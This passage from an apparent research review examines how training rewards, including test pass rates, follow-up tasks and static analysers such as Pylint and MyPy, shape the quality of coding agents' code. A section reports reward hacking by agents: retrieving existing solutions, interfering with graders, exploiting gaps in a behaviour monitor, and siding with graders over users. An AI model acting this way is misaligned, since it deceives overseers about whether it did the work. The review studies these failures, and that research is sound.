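In the simplest example, the program calls a function named `add`, and the agent extends the function in three steps: whole numbers first, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large whole numbers. C++ allows several functions with the same name, so one solution is to write a copy for each type. Another is a template, which works for any type that supports addition:

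```cpp
// One copy per type
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
// ...and so on for the remaining types

// One definition for every type
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions give the right sums and pass the functional tests. The structural check accepts only the general version, because the other needs another copy for every new type. Of the 23 combinations, 17 produced separate copies and failed the structural check.

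Overall, 36.2% of the attempts passed both sets of checks, and the best two combinations passed 12 of the 21 projects. The pass rate was 53.5% on the single changes and 20.6% on the sequences. Another 13.3% of all attempts passed the functional tests but failed the structural check. These 64 attempts, more than a quarter of the 239 that passed the functional tests, had the fault that their project was designed to provoke.

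Most failures were still ordinary ones, where the code did not work or did not compile. This is partly because the agents could read the project but not run anything. The differences between the rows are also uncertain, since there were only two or three projects for each pressure and one attempt at each project.

The structural checks are open to dispute. A reviewer might be happy with four one-line copies of `add`, especially since the template also accepts types nobody asked for, such as text, which it would join. Some checks search the code for particular words. One looks for a new type with a name like `SortView`, although the task description doesn't reveal the intended design. Zhu and colleagues say that such names follow the project's pattern. Still, an agent could use the intended design but fail because it chose another name, as with the pylint test that required `get_annotation`.

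### Later tasks as a training reward

A structural check needs an author who knows in advance what good code will look like. A later task needs no such opinion, which makes it attractive as a reward. The simplest version would multiply the present test result by the success rate on a follow-up task:

$$r_i = c_i \times \frac{\text{follow-up runs that succeed}}{\text{all follow-up runs}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passes today's tests and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent raised the shop's threshold correctly in nine of ten runs after patch A and in six of ten after patch B, the rewards would be 0.9 and 0.6, while a test-based reward would be 1 for both.

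The expense is easy to estimate. One pass of the training run described earlier, with 32 attempts at each task, produced 177,440 attempts. Eight follow-up runs for every attempt would bring the total to about 1.6 million. At the $1.51 that GPT 5.5 cost per SlopCodeBench checkpoint, the bill would go from roughly $270,000 to $2.4 million. (A company that trains its own model wouldn't pay list prices, but it would still need nine times the computation.)

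Even eight runs would give a noisy result. Suppose that agents complete a follow-up task 60% of the time on good code and 54.4% of the time on worse code, a difference of 5.6 percentage points, which is the average gap Pan and colleagues measured. You would need about 600 runs on each version for the gap to be twice its standard error. Training averages over thousands of tasks, so it doesn't need a reliable result for every comparison, but most of the variation in each reward would be due to chance.

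Follow-up tasks also add delay, because each one has to wait for the previous one to finish. GPT 5.5 took six minutes per checkpoint on average, so a chain of eight checkpoints takes about 48 minutes. The problems maintainers worry about may take years to appear, which is too long for any training run to wait.

A failure at the fifth checkpoint could come from a bad decision at the first, a slip at the fifth or a hard specification. Giving all 32 attempts the same follow-up task accounts for a hard specification, because it lowers every attempt's score and the advantage formula subtracts the group's average. But this doesn't identify which decision within an attempt caused the failure, so the update still applies equally to every step. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* lists this problem, known as credit assignment, among the directions for future work on long tasks.

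Agents could also learn to exploit such a reward by completing follow-up tasks in advance. Both Patel and colleagues and Pan and colleagues had to set aside cases in which an agent's earlier code happened to solve the later task. In training, such cases would earn a high reward, and agents would learn to add features that nobody had requested, which is a reason maintainers reject patches. A trainer could discard these cases and draw follow-up tasks at random from a large pool, so that agents couldn't guess them.

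No published training run appears to have used performance on later tasks as a reward. The code-generation methods that Masud and colleagues survey all evaluate code on the current task, through final tests, scores for intermediate steps or resemblance to a reference solution. The history of almost any project provides a series of later tasks, and Pan and colleagues have shown how to check that a sequence of changes and their tests fit together.

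### If agents do the maintaining

All of this assumes that maintainable code is still worth having. Programmers value short functions and clear names largely because people can hold only a little in their heads at once. An agent can read thousands of lines in seconds and doesn't get bored. If agents will do most of the future work, perhaps they should write code in whatever style works best for them, and if the code becomes a mess, a better model can clean it up next year.

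There is good evidence for this view. Pan and colleagues found that working code written by agents gave later agents no measurable trouble. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result using six pairs of projects that behaved alike but differed in cleanliness. They made each pair by having agents either spoil clean code or tidy messy code. In one pair, the messy version had 2,825 analyser warnings and the clean one 94. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 attempts in all, and its pass rate was the same on both.

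People may also cope better than expected with code written using AI. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The largest field study on this side is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. The company's chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it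 should have risen if the new code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A low revert rate shows that the code wasn't breaking badly, but it is weak evidence that the code is maintainable. Nobody would revert patch B, because it fixed the bug. When the threshold changed and customers started paying the wrong amount, somebody would submit a new bug fix, and the revert count would stay at zero. He et al. likewise warn that their measures cover short periods and can miss both defects and poor maintainability. They estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

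The gains also varied with the age of the repository. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Agents may struggle with code that has had years to decay, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

### What messy code costs agents

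Poorly written code can make an agent's later work more expensive even when it passes the tests. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the start to the end of a problem. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a program with more features takes more reading. But the number of lines was the best predictor of cost, and a program is longer than it needs to be when nearly half its lines are duplicated or wasteful.

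The controlled comparison found a smaller effect. On clean code, the agents that Trivedi and Schmitt tested used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The agents also returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser they used to define "clean". Even so, the token saving was small given how different they had made the two versions of the code.

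Messy code seems to affect weaker models more. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) tested models on reorganising code without changing what it did. Medium-sized models broke the program significantly more often when the code scored badly on a maintainability scale designed around human readers. Claude Code showed no significant difference. If that pattern holds, messy code will matter less as models improve, at least for changes of this size.

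*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Projects that adopted Cursor added several times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Analyser warnings rose by 30% and total complexity by 42%, and those increases lasted.

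Most of the extra complexity came from the increase in the amount of code. After adjusting for size, the researchers estimated that Cursor increased complexity by about 9%. They also found that projects tended to add less code after warnings or complexity rose, as one would expect if messy code slows people down. But they estimated that complexity would have had to triple to cancel out the initial gain. They suspect that many developers also lost patience with the tool and stopped using it.

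Cursor has changed a great deal since then, but a later field study of autonomous agents, cited in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), found a similar pattern, with about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity. The average may hide large differences between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code from five agents after it was merged and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. This suggests that poor maintainability results from how developers build and train particular agents, which they could change.

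### The people who still have to read it

The argument for letting agents write as they please works only if nobody else needs to understand the code. People are still responsible for it. They decide whether a change is safe to release, answer for it when customers lose money, and are supposed to notice when an agent has done something it shouldn't have.

Human reviewers are already reading less. At the company that told its staff to double their output, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had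 on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%.

Reviewers with half as much time for each change need code they can follow quickly. They can check a rule in a moment if it appears once, in the file where everyone expects it. To approve patch B with confidence, a reviewer would have to compare two fee tables and work through three conditions. Automated reviewers can do some of this work, but then someone has to be able to tell when they are wrong.

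Training only on a reward based on later tasks could also leave code no easier for people to check. If an agent carries out those tasks, the reward measures how easily agents can work with the code, and the experiments with clean and messy projects suggest that a capable agent can succeed on code that a person would find very hard to read.

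## What a pass/fail reward teaches an agent

A maintainer would prefer patch A to patch B, but a reward that depends only on passing tests gives both the same score. Suppose an agent attempts the shop's bug eight times. Two attempts resemble patch A, two resemble patch B and four fail the tests. The rewards are then four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantage formula gives

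$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.5}{0.5} = +1 \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0 - 0.5}{0.5} = -1$$

Training therefore reinforces patches A and B equally. The agent gets better at fixing the bug, which is the purpose of the reward, but it learns nothing about which fix a maintainer would want.

Pass/fail rewards raise test scores. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve an open model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 5.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on which agent software ran the model.

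### The agent's starting habits

Equal advantages don't guarantee that the agent will keep writing patches A and B in the same proportions. Suppose it already leans towards workarounds, so that three of the eight attempts resemble patch B, one resembles patch A and four fail. Each passing attempt still has an advantage of +1, but the total is +3 for patch B and only +1 for patch A.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use a simplified version of GRPO that keeps a separate score for every possible answer. A higher score makes an answer more likely. After each round, an answer's score changes in proportion to the total advantage of the attempts that gave it. In the example, patch B's score would rise three times as much as patch A's, so its lead in likelihood would grow even though both patches earn the same reward. Language models don't store a separate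 score for each answer, so the result applies to them less exactly, but it suggests that pass/fail training can entrench whichever passing style an agent started with.

If the agent reaches a point where every option will pass, the average push is zero. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, prove this for what they call a silent fork, a step at which some of the agent's options do more than the task needs but all lead to the same outcome. The contribution of a situation $s$ to the training update is

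$$\sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, $\nabla$ gives the change to the model that would raise this probability, and $Q(s, a)$ is the expected reward after the action. If the expected reward is the same number $c$ for every action, it moves outside the sum:

$$c \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the model can raise them all, and the update has no direction to move the model in.

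Luo and colleagues studied excess testing by agents, such as rerunning a test that has already passed, rather than excess code. In their experiments with a small model, runs with unnecessary checks succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. When the instructions didn't say how much checking to do, runs with unnecessary checks took about 1.5 times as long as the model's leaner runs of the same task. Four leading models checked more than such tasks needed in 64% to 98% of runs.

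Another reward, given only to successful runs with no unnecessary steps, made no difference after twelve rounds of training. In 71% of the groups where the instructions left the amount of checking open, every attempt got the same reward, usually because every attempt included at least one unnecessary step. An agent can't learn to avoid a fault from a reward that penalizes it if every attempt has that fault.

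### Habits that spread with success

A test-based reward gives two attempts the same score only when their test results are the same. If a habit makes an attempt more likely to pass, training will strengthen it, whether or not reviewers like it.

Suppose an agent attempts another task eight times. Four attempts add a defensive check, which is code that guards against a problem such as a missing value, and three of those pass. Only one of the four attempts without the check passes. Half of the attempts pass, so each pass again has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for the attempts with the check and 1 − 3 = −2 for those without it. The agent will therefore add such checks more often, perhaps even where the value can never be missing, and reviewers do reject patches for unnecessary checks.

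Now suppose the four attempts have a short function in the right file instead of a defensive check. If tidy structure helps the agent avoid mistakes, the numbers could be the same, and training would then promote this good habit as strongly as it promoted the bad one.

Soubki and colleagues call this process trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that one can judge from the answer alone, such as the number of branches in a patch, the equation is

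$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer, $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the agent's answers, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, which can happen even if the trait only accompanies success and doesn't cause it. A trait that appears in none of the agent's answers can't spread, so training on tests will not produce a clean design that the agent never tries.

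In one test of the equation, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model received a reward only for choosing the correct one. In five of the nine training runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every suggestion, including the wrong ones. It did not pick up this habit when the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time. A model trained without suggestions got 99% of the test questions right, so the questions were not too hard. Wrong answers were never rewarded, but training still taught some models a habit that produced wrong answers later.

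The equation explains a change after it has been measured, and Soubki and colleagues don't claim that it predicts one. Whether learning to pass tests makes code cleaner or messier depends on which coding habits correlate with passing, and only experiments can show that.

### Evidence that quality suffers

Kadam cites two findings that some training methods favour longer answers. Singhal and others found that when models learn from human preferences, much of the improvement in their reward comes from writing more. Liu and others found that GRPO itself has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Either bias might encourage wordy code, but neither study examined code quality. A model's response also includes its written reasoning, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code.

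The closest thing to a controlled experiment on how a pass/fail reward affects code quality comes from a study of a different reward, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with unit tests as the only reward and compared them with the same models before training. The table shows the share of programs that passed an automatic quality check before and after training.

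| Model size (parameters) | Secure database queries | Other security tasks | Type checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 54% → 5% | 36% → 14% | 22% → 17% |
| 3 billion | 46% → 8% | 34% → 28% | 14% → 15% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 6% | 39% → 35% | 16% → 15% |

The database tasks tested whether an attacker could insert commands into a query by typing them into an input field. Training made the largest model's programs more likely to work (65% before, 87% after) but far less likely to be secure. The number of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 50 of 85 to three, so the drop in security wasn't just the result of counting broken programs as secure because they happened to contain nothing unsafe. Presumably the models learned to paste a user's input straight into a query because it was an easy way to get the right result, and the tests contained no attack that would have exposed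 the danger.

The last column comes closest to measuring maintainability, and it barely changed for the two larger models. It comes from a tool that checks for missing or inconsistent type labels, which specify what kind of value a Python function expects. Type labels are a small part of maintainability, and the tool wouldn't detect patch B's pasted fee table. The models were also small, and they wrote short programs from scratch instead of changing a project.

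The effect on speed is milder. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained on correctness alone were no faster than a baseline program, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that standard correctness-only training did worse across a range of speed requirements, and that some of the rewards that included speed raised correctness just as much. Both experiments compare one reward with another, so they show that training on correctness alone misses possible speed gains, not that it makes programs slower than they were before training.

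### Evidence that quality improves

Test-based training can also teach habits that reviewers want. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward was the share of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke any test of existing behaviour. The model's DeepSWE score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and it also improved on five other benchmarks.

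Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's work before and after training on tasks that only the trained version solved. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of the 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the specification required. Another task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded. The original model did this partly by deleting two components that had to stay, while the trained model listed what it had to preserve before editing anything.

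Training also shortened the median attempt, from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. A test-based reward therefore doesn't always make agents take more steps.

These are real improvements in completeness and care, but Mehta and colleagues did not measure how maintainable the code was. They also chose examples from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so the trained model was bound to look more thorough. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and sells this kind of training data.

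In a broader comparison of thirteen current models, Kadam found that those that solved more programming-contest problems also wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. The models were given no instructions about quality. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise and fall together exactly, −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

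| Measure | Correlation with contest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Quality rating by a model judge | 0.90 |
| Security warnings per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Programs both working and secure, first benchmark (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Programs both working and secure, second benchmark (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Efficiency, first benchmark (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
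| Efficiency, second benchmark (Mercury) | 0.15 |

The result for whole projects is similar except on efficiency. On two benchmarks that ask the agent to speed up existing code, scores correlated strongly with the ability to build features (0.95 and 0.98). Stronger models can evidently write faster code when asked, but they aren't much more likely to do so by default.

This comparison counts against the claim that models that pass more tests must write worse code. It doesn't show that test-based training improved the code, because the thirteen models also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in every other stage of training. Their developers may also have rewarded quality directly. METR's maintainers saw clear differences in code quality between models with almost equal test scores, so test scores alone can't account for quality.

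No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of test-only training on coding agents. Such an experiment would train one agent on tests alone and compare its patches before and after, using maintainers' reviews or performance on later tasks. Yao and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they used small models and short programs, and defined maintainability narrowly. On present evidence, training on tests can badly damage a property that the tests don't measure, as happened with database security, but it doesn't always do so.

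### When agents game the tests

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. An agent might find an existing solution instead of working one out, or interfere with the tests. A pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish these behaviors from legitimate work, so training will make them more common if they help the agent pass.

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* measured which shortcuts helped. Overall, 59.99% of attempts by one version of the Qwen-Turbo model passed. Attempts that interfered with the grading software passed only 41.47% of the time, after the team had closed off many known loopholes. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time. These made up just 4.32% of all attempts, but the hitchhiking argument suggests they would become more common as training went on.

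The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a behaviour monitor. The monitor checks a record of each attempt, including its commands, network use and edits, for known kinds of shortcut. If it finds one, the training software reduces the reward. Periodically, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, and the team adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives the results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

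| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked it higher, but it solved far fewer tasks honestly. Late in that run, honest successes dropped sharply even though the pass rate could stay high.

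The 0.56% rate comes from the same monitor that shaped the training, so it includes only the hacking that the monitor could recognise. If the agent learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the resulting successes would appear in the table as legitimate. The regular updates make this less likely, but the true rate could be higher.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in smaller models. The models started cheating when their real performance stopped improving or began to fall. Those that had learned to cheat on one kind of task also cheated on standard programming problems, though less often on harder ones.

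Training may also change what a model responds to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

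### When misbehaviour spreads

A model that learns to game tests may start to misbehave in other ways. According to Soubki and colleagues' summary, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in code and compared it with a version trained without them. Neither version gave misaligned answers on the study's main test. But the version trained on the hacks showed some other undesirable behaviour, and an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active. They treat this as a possible early warning. Whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour therefore seems to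 depend on the model and how it learns to hack, but even occasional cases give developers a reason beyond code quality to stop test-gaming.

### Honest but poor code

Patch B is a clumsy fix, not a hack. An agent could write it after reading the issue and finding the wrong total. A monitor that looks for forbidden shortcuts would find none, so patch B would count in the Qwen team's table as "clean", the team's term for a pass with no flagged shortcut. The term refers to how the agent reached the pass, not to the quality of the code.

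The text of a patch may not be enough to distinguish the two. Patch B has a special case for orders of exactly 50 pounds, the same total that the new test checks, so an agent that had seen the test might write the same line just to pass it. Here the special case fixes the bug completely, because 50 pounds was the only total that the old rule got wrong. If the old rule had also charged for delivery on orders of 51 pounds, the same line would have passed the test but left those customers paying too much. Tests on more inputs can expose that kind of fault, and the record of the attempt can help show whether the agent was trying to solve the problem.

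Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) define hacking more widely in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their 54 kinds of hack include tangled code, excessive comments and other forms of lower quality. An agent might well produce these to get a higher score from an analyser or model judge that grades style. But an agent can also write tangled code without trying to exploit anything, and penalising that as cheating would require the monitor to judge the code's quality as well as the agent's conduct.

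Even detecting hacks is difficult. Deshpande and colleagues tested leading models of January 2026 on 517 synthetic records of coding work, just over half of which contained a hack. On a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several records side by side, but only 45% when it saw one at a time. The models struggled most with hacks they could recognise only by understanding what the code was for. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect monitor would give patches A and B the same reward.

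## Static analysis as a reward

A reward that distinguishes patch A from patch B has to use the text of the code, and static analysis is the easiest way to produce one. An analyser applies fixed rules, so it needs no test cases and gives the same file the same result every time.

### What analysers compute

Linters look for style violations, such as overlong lines and missing descriptions, and for likely mistakes, such as unused names. To find an unused name, a linter parses the file, lists the names the code defines and checks which never appear again. Duplicate detectors compare stretches of code and report matches that reach a minimum length. Pylint, a popular linter for Python, ignores repeats of fewer than four lines by default, so it would miss the one-line fee table that patch B pastes into checkout.

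To compute cyclomatic complexity, an analyser draws the function as a graph. Each step is a node, and each possible move from one step to the next is an edge. With $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the complexity is

$$V = E - N + 2$$

After patch B, `amount_due` has two conditions, three `return` lines and a shared exit, which makes six nodes. Two edges leave each condition and one leaves each `return`, which makes seven edges. The complexity is therefore 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. After patch A, the function has no conditions and a complexity of 1. Patch A scores better, but both numbers are far below 10, a common limit in linters. A simple fix in the wrong file would also score better than a slightly longer one in the right file.

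It isn't clear how much complexity measures add to a count of lines. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, in which complexity measures carried little information once the researchers had allowed for size. A newer measure, cognitive complexity, gives extra weight to nested conditions. It correlates with how long people take to understand code, but less consistently with whether they understand it correctly.

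Security analysers search for known insecure patterns. Some are single calls, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. Others are paths that data can take through the program. Suppose the shop pastes whatever a customer types into the search box straight into a database query. The analyser marks the search box as a source and the database call as a sink, and reports a fault if text can travel from one to the other without a step that makes it safe. Tools often disagree about which programs are insecure. In one study that Kadam cites, the security linter Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same code.

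### How much of a review they can cover

In *Concerns identified in code review* (2022), Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe sorted 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven open-source Java projects into 116 types. They found that tools could detect 157 of the concerns (38%) without false alarms or missed cases. Existing tools could already find 22% of the 417, and simple new rules could find another 16%.

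| Group | Example of a concern | Concerns | Automatically detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A stray space at the end of a line | 61 | 61 |
| Documentation for users of the code | The description gives a time limit in the wrong unit | 68 | 37 |
| Implementation | A better library function exists | 62 | 19 |
| Naming | A variable name tells the reader nothing | 19 | 4 |
| Logic and functionality | The output is wrong | 59 | 2 |
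| Design | A class is in the wrong package | 31 | 0 |
| All others | A slow method, or an unexplained number | 117 | 34 |

Appearance, which formatters mostly handle already, accounts for 61 of the 157 concerns that tools could detect. Tools could detect 96 (27%) of the 356 concerns that aren't about appearance.

A reward does not need perfect detection. A tool that spots bad names most of the time could still be useful in training, so analysers may cover more than 38% of the concerns if trainers accept some errors. But rules differ between projects. Reviewers at JGit objected to braces around single-line statements, while reviewers at its sister project EGit objected when they were missing. A reward that applied one rule to both projects would penalise correct style in one of them.

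None of the 31 design concerns could be detected automatically, so analysers miss faults like patch B's main one, a delivery rule in the wrong file.

### REAL: analysis and tests together

The best-documented attempt to train on analysers' findings is REAL, the method that Yao and colleagues were testing when they measured the damage done by a tests-only reward. It computes the reward as follows:

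1. The model writes a short Python program for a given problem.
2. An analyser inspects the program. For security tasks, it traces routes from sources to sinks and covers 18 kinds of weakness. For maintainability tasks, the type checker MyPy looks for missing or inconsistent type labels.
3. The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything.
4. The functionality reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes.
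5. The training software combines the two:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

6. A program that can't run gets −1 instead.

In one of the paper's examples, a function converts temperatures but labels its input as text. MyPy reports that the code divides text by a number, and that the function doesn't state what kind of value it returns. The first is a likely bug and the second is missing documentation, but either one alone reduces the quality reward to 0.

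The table shows the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on problems it had not trained on. "Clean" means the analyser found no problems in the code.

| Reward | Type tasks: working | Clean | Both | Database tasks: working | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59% | 16% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
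| Analysis only | 56% | 94% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and analysis | 67% | 92% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Adding the analyser barely reduced the number of working programs, and it prevented the collapse in database security. Training also worked far better than instructions. When Yao and colleagues asked the untrained model for maintainable code, the share of clean programs on the type tasks rose only from 16% to 23%.

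The figures in the "clean" columns come from MyPy, though, which also supplied the reward. They show that the model learned to pass MyPy's checks, which is useful to a team that uses MyPy, but not that a programmer would find the code easier to change. A model could pass many type checks by labelling values `Any`, which makes MyPy accept almost any use of them.

If the test and quality rewards are weighted equally, a program that passes every test but has a security hole scores 0.5, the same as a harmless program that runs but fails every test. Giving the quality reward only to programs that pass their tests would lower the second program's score to 0.

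### A graded score from Pylint

REAL's quality reward is all or nothing, so a program with one finding scores the same as a program with twenty. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead used a graded reward, which was Pylint's overall score (0 to 10) divided by 10. A program received this reward only if the software could extract code from the answer and parse it.

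They compared the Pylint reward with four others: whether the answer contained code, whether the code parsed, how closely it resembled a reference solution, and what share of the tests it passed. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Two write code from left to right, and two are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps.

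Training on Pylint alone often improved correctness as much as training on tests. Across four models and five benchmarks, the Pylint-trained version solved more problems in 12 of 20 comparisons, the test-trained version solved more in seven, and they tied in one. Ouyang and colleagues call the Pylint reward a strong alternative, particularly because running tests roughly doubled the training time for the left-to-right models. One explanation is that Pylint reports real errors, such as names that the code never defines, and gives partial credit on hard problems where nearly every attempt fails the tests.

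The advantage is not reliable. For one model, the gap on HumanEval was 0.854 to 0.848, or one problem out of 164. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 0.884 to 0.854 on HumanEval after training on Pylint, but rose to 0.915 after training on tests instead. Adding Pylint to a combination that already included tests lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's scores on three benchmarks, raised its score slightly on one and left the other unchanged.

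Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether the programs worked, and they acknowledge that their rewards might rank differently on readability or maintainability. Their experiment therefore supports using Pylint as a low-compute aid to correctness, but it doesn't show whether reviewers would prefer the resulting code.

The shop gives some reason for doubt. By default, Pylint calculates its score as

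$$\text{score} = 10 - 10 \times \frac{5e + w}{s}$$

where $e$ is the number of errors, $w$ the number of other findings and $s$ the number of statements, with 0 as the minimum. Neither version of the shop's code has any descriptions, so Pylint reports four missing ones in each: one for each file and one for each function. Counting the line that imports the shared rule into checkout, the code has eight statements after patch A and 13 after patch B. Patch A therefore scores 5.0 and patch B scores 6.9. The clumsy fix gets the higher reward because its extra statements dilute the same four findings.

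### Empty code

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for quality alone, and it learned to produce empty code or comments, because an analyser finds no faults in a program that does nothing. They therefore added tests to the reward.

Their published results show a milder version of the problem. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, trained on the type tasks with static analysis as its only reward. Its share of clean programs rose from 22% to 99.8%, but its share of working programs fell from 20% to 4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of working programs fell by only about three points on the same tasks, so the damage may depend on how well a model writes working code before this training.

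Even without a deliberate trick, penalties for findings favour short programs. Suppose each line has a 2% chance of triggering a finding, independently of the others. The chance that a program of $n$ lines is clean is $0.98^n$, which is 100% for an empty program, 82% for ten lines and 36% for 50. Kadam's review reports that rewards based only on analysers push models towards short or empty code. It also cites a case in which effectively empty output got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines length and complexity. Dividing the findings by the length of the program, as Pylint does, removes this incentive but creates one to add harmless statements.

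Static analysis can also find no problems in broken code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave Bandit's findings a weight of 0.4 in the reward for a small model. In a pilot evaluation with 20 problems per version, 15% to 60% of each version's programs were valid Python. Every program, valid or not, counted as free of security findings, so the security score could not distinguish the versions.

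Ouyang and colleagues required each answer to contain some code and parse successfully, which rules out blank answers. That may be why their Pylint-only training did not collapse in the same way, although the fairly short runs may also explain it. A trivial program with a good description would still pass both checks.

Other ways of satisfying an analyser are harder to spot. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed CodeQL. Deleting a safety check can also go unnoticed, because many rules detect dangerous code but not missing protective code.

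### Compared with simply trying again

A method that checks and revises a program calls the model several times, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison gives a simpler method the same number of calls. Kadam's controlled comparison, from October 2026, did this for ten techniques on four models. The simpler method, itself one of the ten, was best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs, discards those that fail the task's example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest analyser findings, weighted by severity.

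The analyser loop instead revises one program. In each round, the model sees up to three findings from the tools Pylint, Bandit and Safety, with security problems first. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and reduces the number of findings. The table compares the two methods, at four calls each, with a single attempt. Issues are maintainability findings per thousand lines, and the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the code from 1 to 5.

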